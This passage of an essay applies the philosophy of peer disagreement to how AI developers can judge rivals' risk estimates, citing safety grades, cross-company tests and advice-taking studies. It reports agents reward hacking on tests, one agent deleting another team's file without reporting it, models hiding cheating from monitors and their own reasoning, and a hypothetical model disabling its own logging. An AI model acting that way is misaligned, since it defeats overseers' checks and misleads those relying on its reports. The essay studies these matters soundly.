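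Developers make many forecasts that can be checked later, such as how capable the next model will be, how long a safeguard will resist attack and what an outside tester will find. A rival can score the ones they publish. But a record without incidents is very weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose one company thinks each release has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a serious incident and another thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000. The probability of twenty releases without an incident is about 82% on the first estimate and 98% on the second, so such a record favours the second estimate by a factor of only 1.2.

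A developer's record of keeping promises is also different from its record of forecasting. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approached certain danger thresholds. That is a good reason to doubt their next pledge, but much less reason to doubt their estimates of risk. A company could even break a promise because it had learned something.

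### What outside appraisals measure

AI companies have more third-party appraisals than any of Goldman's other four kinds of evidence. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test for made-up facts, so they made few errors but were less useful. Anthropic's praise for o3 is more credible than praise for its own models would have been. However, the tests only covered how six models behaved in artificial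 situations, not how well either company forecasts risk.

The AI Safety Index assesses companies as well as their models. Its Summer 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Seven experts graded each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered a survey about their practices.

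The overall grade is a poor measure of judgment because it also covers matters such as privacy, watermarks and military contracts. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company that considers the risk low has an obvious reason not to sign, so its grade suffers partly because of its opinion on the disputed question. A rival that used the grade to decide whose opinion to trust would be reasoning in a circle. Goldman notices a similar problem with academic credentials, which partly reflect agreement with the people who award them. The grade for risk assessment is more relevant because it uses indicators such as tests for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside testers. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+, so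 it is little help in ranking them. Krishan adds that none of the nine companies runs human uplift trials, which test whether access to a model makes it easier for people to cause real harm.

Gray Swan launched a tracker of AI agents' behavior in December 2026. To test for reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task, Gray Swan gives agents 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which they cheated. The scenarios span 11 environments, and each variant is repeated five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and filed no report. The rates for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in the table below appear in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються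 шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Developer | Overall safety grade, July 2026 | Risk assessment grade | Cheating rate of selected models, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

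Anthropic has the highest overall grade and OpenAI has the lowest cheating rate, so which developer is safest depends on the measure. A cheating rate also describes a model's conduct rather than its developer's judgment of risk. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, so using cheating rates to assess judgment would lead to contradictory conclusions about the same company.

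Low rates do show that a company can train a model to behave well under test conditions, a skill relevant to some disputes. A test of the company's judgment would compare the results with its predictions. For example, one developer might predict that its model will cheat in 40% of runs, and Gray Swan might then measure 41%. Another might predict 0.1% and get a result of 5%. The second developer has the better-behaved model, but its estimate was wrong by a factor of 50. If developers published their predictions before each test, they would soon have the track records that Goldman recommends.

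### Why the company that reports most failures may be the most observant

The number of failures a company reports depends on how many occur, what share of them it notices and what share of those it publishes. Suppose one company has 20 incidents in a year, notices 80% of them and publishes all of those. Another has 60 incidents, notices 10% and publishes half of those. The careful company will report 16 incidents and the careless one 3.

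AISI's results suggest that a developer should worry more when a rival reports no failures than when it reports many. Every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it at least sometimes. Models did not reliably admit to it when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI considers its figures lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. A developer that has found no cheating has probably not looked hard enough, or has relied on its models to disclose it.

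The same caution applies to dramatic incidents, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents that Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) mention in *AISN #79*. Those two companies have the highest overall safety grades. Their rivals may have safer agents, have less capable agents, or keep worse records of what their agents do, and the lack of news about similar incidents does not show which.

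A company may report many failures because it pays more attention to them, is more candid about them, or has more of them. A rival can get some idea of which explanation is right by checking who discovered each problem. A company that usually finds its own problems deserves more credit than one that usually hears about them from victims. A rival can also look for a test that an outsider has run the same way on both companies' models. If the models fail equally often but one company reports five times as many incidents from a similar amount of use, that company is probably paying more attention or being more candid.

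### Letting competitors review new models

Musk's suggestion that rivals test each other's models would give developers more evidence about one another. In an interview with *The Economist* quoted by Huamani, he suggested giving competitors a week or two with each new model. He doubted that government officials without deep technical understanding could tell whether a model should be released. He argued that competitors could point out problems and that they "have an incentive to keep the others honest".

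Competitors have the expertise, but their incentives are more mixed than Musk suggests. A reviewer gains if a rival's launch is late, so it may exaggerate what it finds. Two companies that review each other repeatedly could also learn to be lenient with each other. A week or two is also a short time for a review. AISI says that time pressure may make it hard for outside evaluators to do the checking that high-confidence results require. It also says that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator.

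These reviews could test a developer's judgment as well as its models if the developer first gave a neutral party a sealed list of the flaws it already knew about. If the competitor then finds 15 flaws and 12 are on the list, the developer had noticed about 80% of what a capable outsider could find. If only 3 are on the list, it had noticed about 20%, and its rivals should think less of its attentiveness. Both figures probably overestimate the share of all flaws the developer knows about, because both companies will tend to find the easiest ones.

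Secrecy limits the evidence that developers can exchange. A model's behaviour can reveal how its maker trained it, and a competitor with early access could use its outputs to train another model. Some evidence is dangerous to share with anyone, such as a working attack on widely used software or instructions for making a pathogen. Companies are therefore likely to hold back the logs and unreleased models that would be most useful for judging the companies themselves. Reviewers who see only the finished product can't learn much about how the model behaves inside the company, where it may have more access and fewer safeguards.

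Antitrust law is the other obstacle, because US law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a method for detecting deception is unlikely to cause trouble, but exchanging launch dates and details of unreleased products can help competitors coordinate in ways that harm their customers. An agreement to delay a model until rivals approve it looks even more like an agreement to restrict supply. Altman stated that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption to act on safety. This is plausible for steps a company takes alone, but less clearly true of Musk's proposal, which gives every competitor advance knowledge of a product and some influence over its release.

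An independent body could avoid part of both problems by examining confidential evidence and sharing only its conclusions. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to accept could do this. Hassabis has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US stockbrokers. He thinks the industry would probably have to fund it so that it could attract talented staff and pay for large-scale testing. The cancer-drug studies are a reason to be careful about how that money reaches the evaluators.

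### Rating a rival on three questions

An invented example with two developers, Alder and Birch, shows how such evidence might combine. Alder has the more capable models. It reported 5 incidents last year, while Birch reported 30 from a similar amount of use. An outside laboratory gave both companies' agents the same test and found misconduct in 4% of runs for each. Birch reviewed Alder's newest model and found 10 flaws, only 4 of which were on Alder's sealed list. For each of three yes-or-no questions, Alder asks how likely it is to be right if Birch sincerely disagrees.

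| Question | In Alder's favour | In Birch's favour | Alder's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Alder's new model switch off its own logging at least once in its first six months of use? | Months of internal logs; right in 8 of 12 past disagreements about its models | Found 6 flaws that Alder had missed | 0.60 |
| Will today's monitoring methods still catch most misconduct by models built in 2029? | Experience with more capable models | More thorough search for failures | 0.50 |
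| Will Birch release its next model before June? | Almost nothing | Sets the date | 0.10 |

Alder's staff would probably have put the logging question at 0.90, since they have the logs and people tend to overrate their own judgment. The record of past disagreements is a better starting point because it already reflects both the benefit of having the logs and any mistakes Alder made in reading them. Eight out of 12 is 0.67, and the flaws that Alder missed are a reason to go a little lower, though how much lower is a guess. With only 12 cases, a true rate anywhere between about 0.35 and 0.90 could easily produce that record, so Birch may be Alder's superior even on Alder's own model.

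The 0.50 for monitoring methods reflects ignorance, because no past disagreement has tested either company on anything similar and Alder has no principled way to weigh its experience against Birch's thoroughness. Alder should revise this number readily when it learns more. The 0.10 for the release date applies to what Birch's managers believe, which may differ from what they announce. If Birch has met only half of its announced dates and announces a May release, Alder should have a credence of about 0.50 that the release will happen then.

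Birch can fill in the same table for itself, and the two companies can compare their ratings before either reveals its answers. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so the chances they give themselves of being right should add up to 1. If Birch puts its chance on the logging question at 0.70 and Alder puts its own at 0.60, the total is 1.30, so at least one of them has overrated itself, though they can't tell which from the total alone.

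## Why a disagreement cannot itself show who is superior

Suppose Alder and Birch reveal their answers to the logging question. Alder predicts that its new model will not switch off its own logging in the first six months, and Birch predicts that it will. Before hearing this, Alder gave itself a 60% chance of being right if the two disagreed. Alder may want to raise that figure because Birch seems to have got an easy question wrong, but its only evidence of Birch's mistake is the analysis that Birch disputes.

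### The rule against circular dismissal

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen applies a rule called Independence to anyone deciding whether to change a belief because someone else disagrees. They must assess the other person's credentials without relying on their own reasoning for that belief. The rule forbids a developer to argue: "They disagree with us. We are right. So they are wrong, and we needn't worry about their opinion." Someone with no expertise could use this argument to dismiss any number of experts, and Birch could use it against Alder just as easily.

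The rule covers the steps of an argument as well as its conclusion. In the restaurant case, Christensen cannot say "our shares come to $42.87 before rounding, so $45 is wrong", because the $42.87 comes from the calculation in dispute. If his friend accepts the $42.87 and still insists on $45, he can use that figure as evidence that she is wrong. Similarly, Alder can cite logs that Birch accepts as accurate, but not its own disputed theory of why the model would leave its logging on.

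Facts about how people reached their answers can count as evidence of who is superior. Elga imagines a friend who cannot think straight in hot weather, although you can. If you were 80% confident beforehand that she would be the mistaken one in a hot-day disagreement, you should be 80% confident that she is mistaken when one happens. A developer may likewise trust a rival's answer less because the rival rushed its tests or ignored half its data.

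Often there is no earlier rating to go back to. For example, Alder may have studied its model for months before it knew anything about Birch. Elga proposes setting aside the disputed reasoning, whenever it took place. Someone who knows Jennifer Lopez both from meeting her and from the tabloids can ask what they would think of her without the tabloids. Similarly, Alder can ask who would probably be right about the logging if it ignored both companies' analyses of that question and kept everything else it knows about Birch.

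### Bootstrapping from unresolved disputes

Elga supports the equal weight view with an argument about what happens to people who favour their own answers. In his example, you and a friend watch a race between Horse A and Horse B. Beforehand, you think that if the two of you disagree about the winner, each of you is equally likely to be mistaken. You then become confident that A won, and she is equally confident that B won.

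Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident that you judged this race correctly and she misjudged it. That would give you some evidence that you are the better judge. But nobody has looked at a photograph of the finish. You have learned only that the two of you disagree, and Elga thinks it absurd that this alone could be evidence that you are the better judge. So 70% confidence must be too high.

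A calculation shows how the false evidence arises. Suppose you know that one of you is right in 80% of your disagreements, but have no idea which. Your credence that you are the better judge is then 0.50. If you were 70% sure that you had called this race correctly, that credence would rise to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

The error grows as the disputes accumulate. Suppose a developer has ten unresolved yes-or-no disputes with a peer, unrelated to one another, and is 70% confident of being right in each. The probability that the peer made at least six of the ten errors is

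> Σ (k = 6 to 10) C(10, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.85

The developer will therefore be about 85% confident that its peer made most of the errors, though nobody has checked any answers. After 100 such disputes, it will be more than 99.99% confident. If it had given itself a 50% chance of being right each time, it would think each company equally likely to have made most of the errors, however many disputes there were.

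A developer that concludes from a disagreement alone that it is the better judge is doing what philosophers call bootstrapping. Elga compares this to testing your colour vision by looking at a red wall, seeing red, and concluding that your eyes worked. Repeating the test with many walls doesn't help, because you are still checking your eyes only against themselves.

The peer can do the same calculation and become 85% confident that the developer made most of the errors, and they can't both be right. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view but agrees with Elga that nobody should automatically favour their own answers. If judges did, even the worse one could treat disagreements caused by its own mistakes as proof that it was better.

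A run of disagreements can still be a good reason to lower your opinion of someone, provided you already had reason to trust yourself more. Christensen illustrates this with almanacs. Suppose 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate and the other 1%, from a careless publisher, are only 1% accurate. You bought yours from an excellent publisher and are sure it is one of the good ones, but you know nothing about a stranger's almanac.

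If the two almanacs disagree about one yes-or-no question, your confidence in your own answer should fall from 98% to about 60%. If they then disagree about 16 more unrelated questions, the stranger almost certainly has a bad almanac, because two good ones would hardly ever disagree 17 times in a row. Your confidence in your first answer should then rise to over 99%. You relied on the number of disagreements and on what you knew about your publisher, not on an assumption that your answers were right, so this isn't bootstrapping.

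A developer would need something comparable to a reputable publisher, such as a good record on forecasts whose outcomes are known. Its disputes with the rival would also have to be unrelated to one another, because ten disagreements that all come from one difference of opinion about how AI will develop should count as little more than one.

### When the other answer looks absurd

Some answers seem to discredit the person who gives them. Elga discusses a version of the restaurant case in which you calculate that each share of a modest dinner is $28 and your friend says $280. You should surely be more confident in your own answer, yet her answer seems to be your only reason for considering her less reliable.

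Elga replies that your reaction to the other person's answer is one of the circumstances of the disagreement, and you could have taken it into account beforehand. Before doing the sum, you might have thought the two of you equally likely to be right in an ordinary disagreement, but yourself much more likely to be right if her answer struck you as insane. You lose that advantage if she finds your answer equally insane and each of you has admitted defeat in about half of your past disputes of that kind.

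Kelly has a simpler explanation, using a case in which your friend says a share is $450 but the whole bill is less than that. You know the total and that a share can't exceed it, and this evidence overwhelms her opinion. Kelly sees no need to set the disputed evidence aside. But if your friend accepts the total, that part of your reasoning isn't in dispute, so Independence also allows you to use it.

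Christensen considers a harder case, in which neither answer is absurd. You work out your share on paper, check it several ways with a reliable calculator, and get $43 every time. Your friend seems to have been just as careful and says $45. Christensen agrees with the many people who think you should barely lower your confidence in $43, but his reason doesn't rely on the disputed calculation. Two people who both checked so carefully would almost never get different answers, so something strange has happened. One of you may be joking, lying or badly confused. You can rule out most of these possibilities for yourself but not for her.

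The same private knowledge is almost useless when you disagree over a quick mental calculation. To see why, suppose the chance of something strange is 1 in 1,000 for her and 1 in 10,000 for you.

| | Chance of an ordinary slip, for each of you | Your chance of being right if you disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Quick mental sum | 1 in 20 | about 50% |
| Repeated checks | 1 in 100,000 | about 90% |

When slips are common, a slip is almost certainly the explanation, and you are as likely to have made it as she is.

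According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that if you are highly justified in a belief, you may downgrade a peer who denies it, such as a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4. She rejects Independence for this reason. The Encyclopedia lists Christensen and Katia Vavova among the critics who doubt that strong justification is what permits the downgrade. In Christensen's counterexample, a friend holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery. You add up the numbers on it, find that the total doesn't match the winning number, and become even surer that the ticket lost. The friend does the same sum and shouts "I won!" You had excellent reason to think the ticket had lost, but it would be wrong to conclude that your friend can't add.

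AI developers can rarely dismiss a rival's view on the grounds that it is absurd. A company that puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10% may find a rival's estimate of zero ridiculous, but the rival probably thinks the same of the 10%. They have no record of settled disputes that would show whose sense of absurdity is more reliable. Private knowledge is also less useful in disputes between groups, as Christensen (2014) explains in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*. You may know that you are sober and sincere, but you can't know this about everyone on your side, and it is hard to believe that everyone on the other side is drunk or joking. Christensen mentions one exception, which he considers contrived, in which you know that one of the groups was paid to express its opinion and that you were not. This is more realistic in disputes between companies, but people on both sides are paid by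 their companies, so the exception favors neither.

### Disputes entangled with other disputes

In Elga's other hard case, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and what part rights play in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. Ann never counted Beth as a peer on this question, so she hasn't demoted Beth for disagreeing.

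Elga thinks most political disputes are like this, which is why the equal weight view doesn't require people to suspend judgment on everything controversial. The view can even require someone to become more confident after a disagreement. If Ann was 70% confident in her view but thought Beth had only a 20% chance of being right if they disagreed, Beth's dissent should raise Ann's confidence to 80%.

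Developers can have the same relationship. Suppose Alder and Birch disagree about whether today's monitoring methods will still catch most misconduct by models built in 2029. Alder also thinks that alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, is very hard. It expects rapid AI progress and thinks companies should not release open weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and modify a model. Birch disagrees on all three points. Alder had given itself a 50% chance of being right about monitoring, but by Ann's reasoning it can now raise that figure, because it believes Birch is wrong about three related matters.

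Alder could mistakenly count one disagreement with Birch as three. A company that expects slow AI progress will also tend to think that there is plenty of time to solve alignment and that open weights will do little harm for years. Suppose Alder initially thinks Birch is equally likely to be a good or a poor judge, and that a poor judge is twice as likely as a good one to be wrong about each question. Three independent errors would make Alder 89% confident that Birch is a poor judge. If all three errors come from one mistaken assumption about speed, Alder should be only 67% confident. Both figures assume that Birch is wrong, which nobody has yet shown.

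Elga considers the objection that Ann should treat the whole cluster of moral questions as one disagreement. She could then no longer hold Beth's views on souls and rights against her, so she might have to treat Beth as a peer. Elga replies that once Ann sets aside so much of her outlook, she has no definite opinion of Beth's moral judgment left. You can ask what you would think of Jennifer Lopez if you set aside what the tabloids say about her, but you can't sensibly ask what you would think of her if you set aside the existence of the Earth. Ann may still respect Beth's mathematical ability, but they also disagree about whether that ability makes someone a better judge of ethics.

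Christensen isn't convinced, because Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments, and this may be enough for some kind of rating. He also thinks that the pressure to compromise fades gradually as a disagreement widens, while Elga's account seems to imply that Ann suddenly stops having any opinion of Beth's judgment.

Christensen prefers a principle on which you must revise your belief only as far as you have good independent reason to think that the other person is about as well informed as you and as likely to reason correctly. If you instead had to revise unless you had independent reason to think yourself the better judge, anyone who disagreed with you about nearly everything could undermine all your beliefs. Christensen's example is a man in a foil hat who has seen Elvis in his waffle and says that most people are deluded. Once you set aside everything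 he disputes, you have no reason left to think yourself the better judge, but you also have no good reason to think he is as well informed as you and as likely to reason correctly, so on Christensen's principle you need not revise.

Alder and Birch have far more in common than Ann and Beth. The two companies agree about how to build models, what counts as a security breach and how to score a forecast. Elga accepts that people who share most of their outlook, and disagree about only a few linked issues, may well be peers and should then give each other's views significant weight. The companies have 12 past disagreements on the logging question with known outcomes, and Alder was right in eight of them. Both companies can accept this record whichever side they take in the current dispute, and neither may ignore it.

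There is less independent evidence about whose judgment is better on the 2029 question. Alder expects later models to deceive their monitors in new ways, so it may say that success in predicting today's models is a poor guide. Birch expects models to change gradually, so it may say that such success is an excellent guide. They then disagree about what counts as good judgment, just as Ann and Beth do. Christensen's principle gives either company little reason to revise its answer. But a lack of independent evidence for Birch's judgment is not evidence for Alder's, so Alder should stay close to its original 50%.

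The principle also has the odd consequence that a rival that disagrees with a company about everything gives it less reason to revise its opinions than a rival that disagrees about one thing. A company could therefore protect its opinions by finding more to argue about. The best safeguard is to break the cluster into claims that events will settle soon, as with the botnet forecast, and to record who turns out to be right.

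Each company may instead accuse the other of bias. Christensen describes a liberal who suspects that conservative economists oppose the minimum wage out of self-interest, and a conservative who suspects that universities prefer to hire liberals. Neither accusation depends on who is right about the minimum wage, so Independence allows both. But people also tend to overestimate evidence for what they already believe, and discrediting an opponent is an indirect way of doing so. Christensen concludes that we should probably be more generous to our opponents than we are inclined to be, especially when we are emotionally invested, and a developer that stands to make billions from a launch is invested.

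Elga says everyone should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind, although his treatment may seem to let people listen only to those who already agree with them. The rating determines only how far the disagreement itself should move you when you don't know the other side's arguments or aren't persuaded by them. He adds that his view requires much more deference than most people show.

### Objections to Independence

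Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, describes the reception of the conciliatory view as largely negative, partly because critics think it depends on false principles. According to Comesaña's *Conciliation and Peer-Demotion in the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2012), conciliatory philosophers think you should always move towards the other person's view in proportion to how much you trusted them beforehand, while their opponents think your response can sometimes depart from that earlier trust. Independence favours the conciliatory side, since it rules out lowering your trust in someone merely because you are sure they got this question wrong.

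Kelly objects that this makes it too hard to correct a mistaken rating. Suppose you meet someone at a seminar who seems sensible, and you take them for a peer. Over the term you disagree often, their arguments seem weak to you, and they answer objections badly, so you stop considering them a peer. Kelly thinks this may be entirely reasonable, especially if your first impression rested on little evidence, even though all your new evidence comes from the disputes.

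Kelly also argues that Elga's bootstrapping argument does not apply to his position, the total evidence view. Elga's absurd result comes from being 70% confident that you are right in every dispute. Kelly does not support that policy, because how confident you should be in each dispute depends on what the evidence supports as well as on who believes what. If you have judged the evidence better in most of your disputes, he thinks you may conclude that you are the better judge.

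Kelly admits that when you are in a dispute, it can be very hard to tell a weak opponent from your own dogmatism. He is probably right that there is a difference even when you can't see it, but this doesn't help a developer that needs to know which case it is in. An outsider with no stake in the dispute can help somewhat by checking whether the rival answered an objection or ignored the data, which doesn't require deciding who is right about the risk.

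The Stanford Encyclopedia describes another of Kelly's cases, in which a historically informed person meets a Holocaust denier who is grossly ignorant of the evidence. Kelly doubts that the informed person would have enough reason left to dismiss the denier if they had to set aside all their reasons for believing that the Holocaust happened. Christensen's principle handles this case as it handles the case of the man in the foil hat, since there is no reason to respect the denier's opinion. Independence also lets the informed person use the denier's ignorance, because it is a fact about how he reached his opinion.

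Christensen's strongest argument is that any sensible theory needs something like Independence. Suppose two friends agree that their bill is $71.20. If they add a 20% tip, split the total evenly and round up to the nearest dollar, it is mathematically certain that each share is $43. If you gave that calculation its full weight, it would outweigh the dissent of a thousand brilliant mathematicians. To take their dissent seriously, you must partly set your calculation aside, even though it is correct.

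The same is true when nobody disagrees. Christensen imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. A volunteer with a 50% chance of having taken it should be less confident in his answers, even if his reasoning seems clear to him and is in fact perfect.

Nobody has yet worked out exactly how much to set aside. If you set aside only the conclusion, you can still argue in a circle from the steps that led to it, but if you set aside everything that supports the belief, you may have nothing left to rate anyone with. Christensen suggests setting aside only the steps that the other person disputes, but calls this a very rough attempt. Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, notes that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean one particular piece of thinking or any reasoning of the same type.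 If Alder asks a new team to repeat its analysis, the new result may count in Alder's favour on the first reading but may not on the second. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents further counterexamples to the rule and proposes an improved version.

### Doubt about the rating itself

A developer that obeys Independence perfectly can still misjudge its rival. Recognising better judgment takes some judgment, so the companies that most need to defer may be the worst at choosing whom to defer to. Asking an auditor for advice doesn't remove the problem, because the developer must first decide whether the auditor is any good. If it asks someone else about the auditor, it must assess that person too, and so on.

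According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher John Hardwig concludes that a novice's trust in an expert is always blind. Goldman uses his five kinds of evidence to argue that it need not be. Of the five, track records are the most promising way to stop the regress, but they can stop it only for questions similar to ones that events have already settled.

Elga makes the more modest claim that even a perfect advisor doesn't deserve absolute trust, because you should never be certain that you can identify good advisors. He would believe a weather forecaster who was confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy.

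Uncertainty about a rating dilutes deference by an amount that is easy to calculate. Suppose Alder thinks there is a 60% chance that Birch is a superior who is right in 90% of their disagreements. Otherwise, Birch is right in 40% of them. When the two disagree, Alder's credence that Birch is right should be

> 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

If Alder had decided that Birch was the superior, it would have used 0.90. The table gives the result for other degrees of doubt.

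| Alder's credence that Birch is the superior | Credence that Birch is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.0 | 0.40 |

Alder should lean towards Birch's answer even if Birch is probably not the superior, as long as the chance that it is exceeds 20%, because Birch would be much better than Alder if it is the superior and only slightly worse if it isn't. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a Birch that isn't the superior would be right in 40% of disagreements. If it would be right in only 10%, Birch's view deserves 58% instead of 70%, and Alder should lean towards it only if the chance that Birch is the superior is above 50%.

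The same method limits how far the regress can move the answer. Suppose Alder doubts the procedure that produced its 60%. It thinks there is a 75% chance that the procedure works, and that if it doesn't, the chance that Birch is the superior is only 30%. Alder's credence that Birch is the superior falls to 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3, or about 0.53, and its credence in Birch's view should now be about 66%. Alder could doubt these numbers too, but as long as it keeps the 90% and the 40%, its credence in Birch's view will stay between them.

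Alder's 60% credence that Birch is the superior must also take account of their disagreement. If Alder expected disagreement to be twice as likely with a Birch who was not the superior, the disagreement lowers the 60% to 43%, and Alder should give Birch's view 61% credence. If Alder instead expected disagreement to be twice as likely with a superior, because a superior would notice things Alder misses, the 60% rises to 75% and Birch's view should get about 78%. Neither adjustment assumes that Alder's answer is correct, so Independence allows both, provided Alder had some reason for its expectations before Birch disagreed.

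## How well people recognise better judges

Alder's 60% credence that Birch is the better judge has to come from what people at Alder think of people at Birch. Psychologists have measured how accurate such opinions are. Most of their experiments use volunteers and questions with known answers, so the results are easy to score but apply only partly to companies that disagree about AI risk.

### Poor performers as judges of themselves and others

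Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that in many fields, doing something well takes the same skill as recognising who does it well. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will make mistakes and will also miss them in her own and other people's writing. Kruger and Dunning gave four groups of Cornell undergraduates a test and asked them where they ranked among their fellow students, on a scale from 0 to 99 with 50 as exactly average. The table shows the results for students who scored in the bottom quarter.

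| Test | Students tested | Actual percentile of the bottom quarter | Percentile where they placed their own ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating jokes as professional comedians do | 65 | 12 | 58 |
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12 | 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 67 |
| Logic puzzles with cards | 140 | 13 | 55 |

Part of this gap is a statistical artefact. According to Scientific American, students in the bottom quarter outscore only 12.5% of the class on average, so if they guess 62% they overestimate themselves by 49.5 points. The top scorers guessed only slightly higher, at 68%. Suppose every student guessed 65%. The bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by 52.5 points and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by 22.5, even if the weak students were no worse than the strong ones at judging themselves. Kruger and Dunning expected this kind of objection and replied that a pure artefact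 would make the two errors equally large, whereas the bottom quarter's error was much larger. But the errors are also unequal in this example, because everyone guesses above average.

Their test with the card puzzles is better evidence. The weakest 37 students solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of 10 but thought they had solved 5.5. The researchers then gave a random half of all the students a short lesson on how to solve them. The weak students who took the lesson lowered their estimate of their original score from 5.3 to 1.0, while those who didn't take it raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3, a difference that an artefact of the scoring would not explain.

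How well people rate others matters most for deference. Kruger and Dunning invited back 17 of the weakest and 19 of the strongest students from the grammar test to grade five other students' tests. The grades the strong students gave had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the weak students, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. If scores follow a bell curve, a strong student would put two tests in the right order about 73% of the time and a weak one about 62%. This comparison involves no self-estimates, so the artefact doesn't affect it, but it is based on only 36 people.

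Seeing other people's tests helped only the strong students rank themselves more accurately. They had assumed that everyone else did about as well as they had, and they raised their own ranking once they saw otherwise. The weak students did not lower their ranking after seeing better work than their own. A developer with poor judgment may likewise read a rival's excellent safety report without recognising its quality, and a developer with good judgment may overrate its rivals until it sees their work.

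Kruger and Dunning limit their claim to fields where skill depends mostly on knowledge. Golf is different, because a bad golfer can know a great deal about the game and can see his ball land in the wrong place. Estimating the risk of a catastrophe is more like grammar, since it depends on knowledge and nothing visible happens when a company gets the estimate wrong.

Betts (2023), in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, concludes from research on cognitive biases that in disputes people care about, they should not be confident that they have identified a peer. Biases distort how we rate ourselves and others, and even how we read a track record, and we can't detect them by introspection. Betts therefore recommends looking outside the literature on peer disagreement for advice. A developer that did so would still have to decide how much to trust its rival. The biases are a better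 reason to replace impressions with scores, wherever scores exist, than to look elsewhere for advice.

### Giving advice too little weight

Psychologists often study advice with a setup called the judge-advisor system. One person, the judge, estimates a quantity such as the distance between two cities. She then sees another person's independent estimate and can revise her own. If she first says 400 km, sees an estimate of 500 km and settles on 430 km, she has given the advice a weight of 30%.

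Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, say that the best weight to give advice is 50% when the judge and adviser are equally competent, or when nobody knows which is better. They also say that judges commonly give advice less weight than its quality deserves, citing Yaniv and Kleinberger's (2000) experiments among others. Granovskiy (2015) describes the same underweighting when people estimate the calories in food, and says it is especially large when they have many advisers.

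One cause is a mistake about averages. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* reports experiments in which people often believed that the average of two estimates is no more accurate than a typical single estimate. That is true only if both estimates err in the same direction. Suppose a meal has 300 calories and two people guess 250 and 370. Their errors are 50 and 70, but the average of their guesses is 310, which is wrong by only 10. If they guess 330 and 370 instead, the average is wrong by 50, which is also the average of their errors. Averaging can help a great deal, and it never does worse than picking one of the two guesses at random would do on average.

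People also give less weight to a track record that they have only read about. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* reports an experiment in which more than 80% of participants in the United States and Japan first answered a question wrongly, then learned that a reliable expert disagreed. Some had watched the expert get earlier questions right, while others had read a summary of that record. The odds of changing their minds were 65% lower for readers than for witnesses in the United States, and 92% lower in Japan. If half the witnesses in each country had changed their minds, about 26% of American readers and 7% of Japanese readers would have done so. AI developers witness their own successes, but they are nearly always in the readers' position when they learn of a rival's.

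### Treating unequal partners as equals

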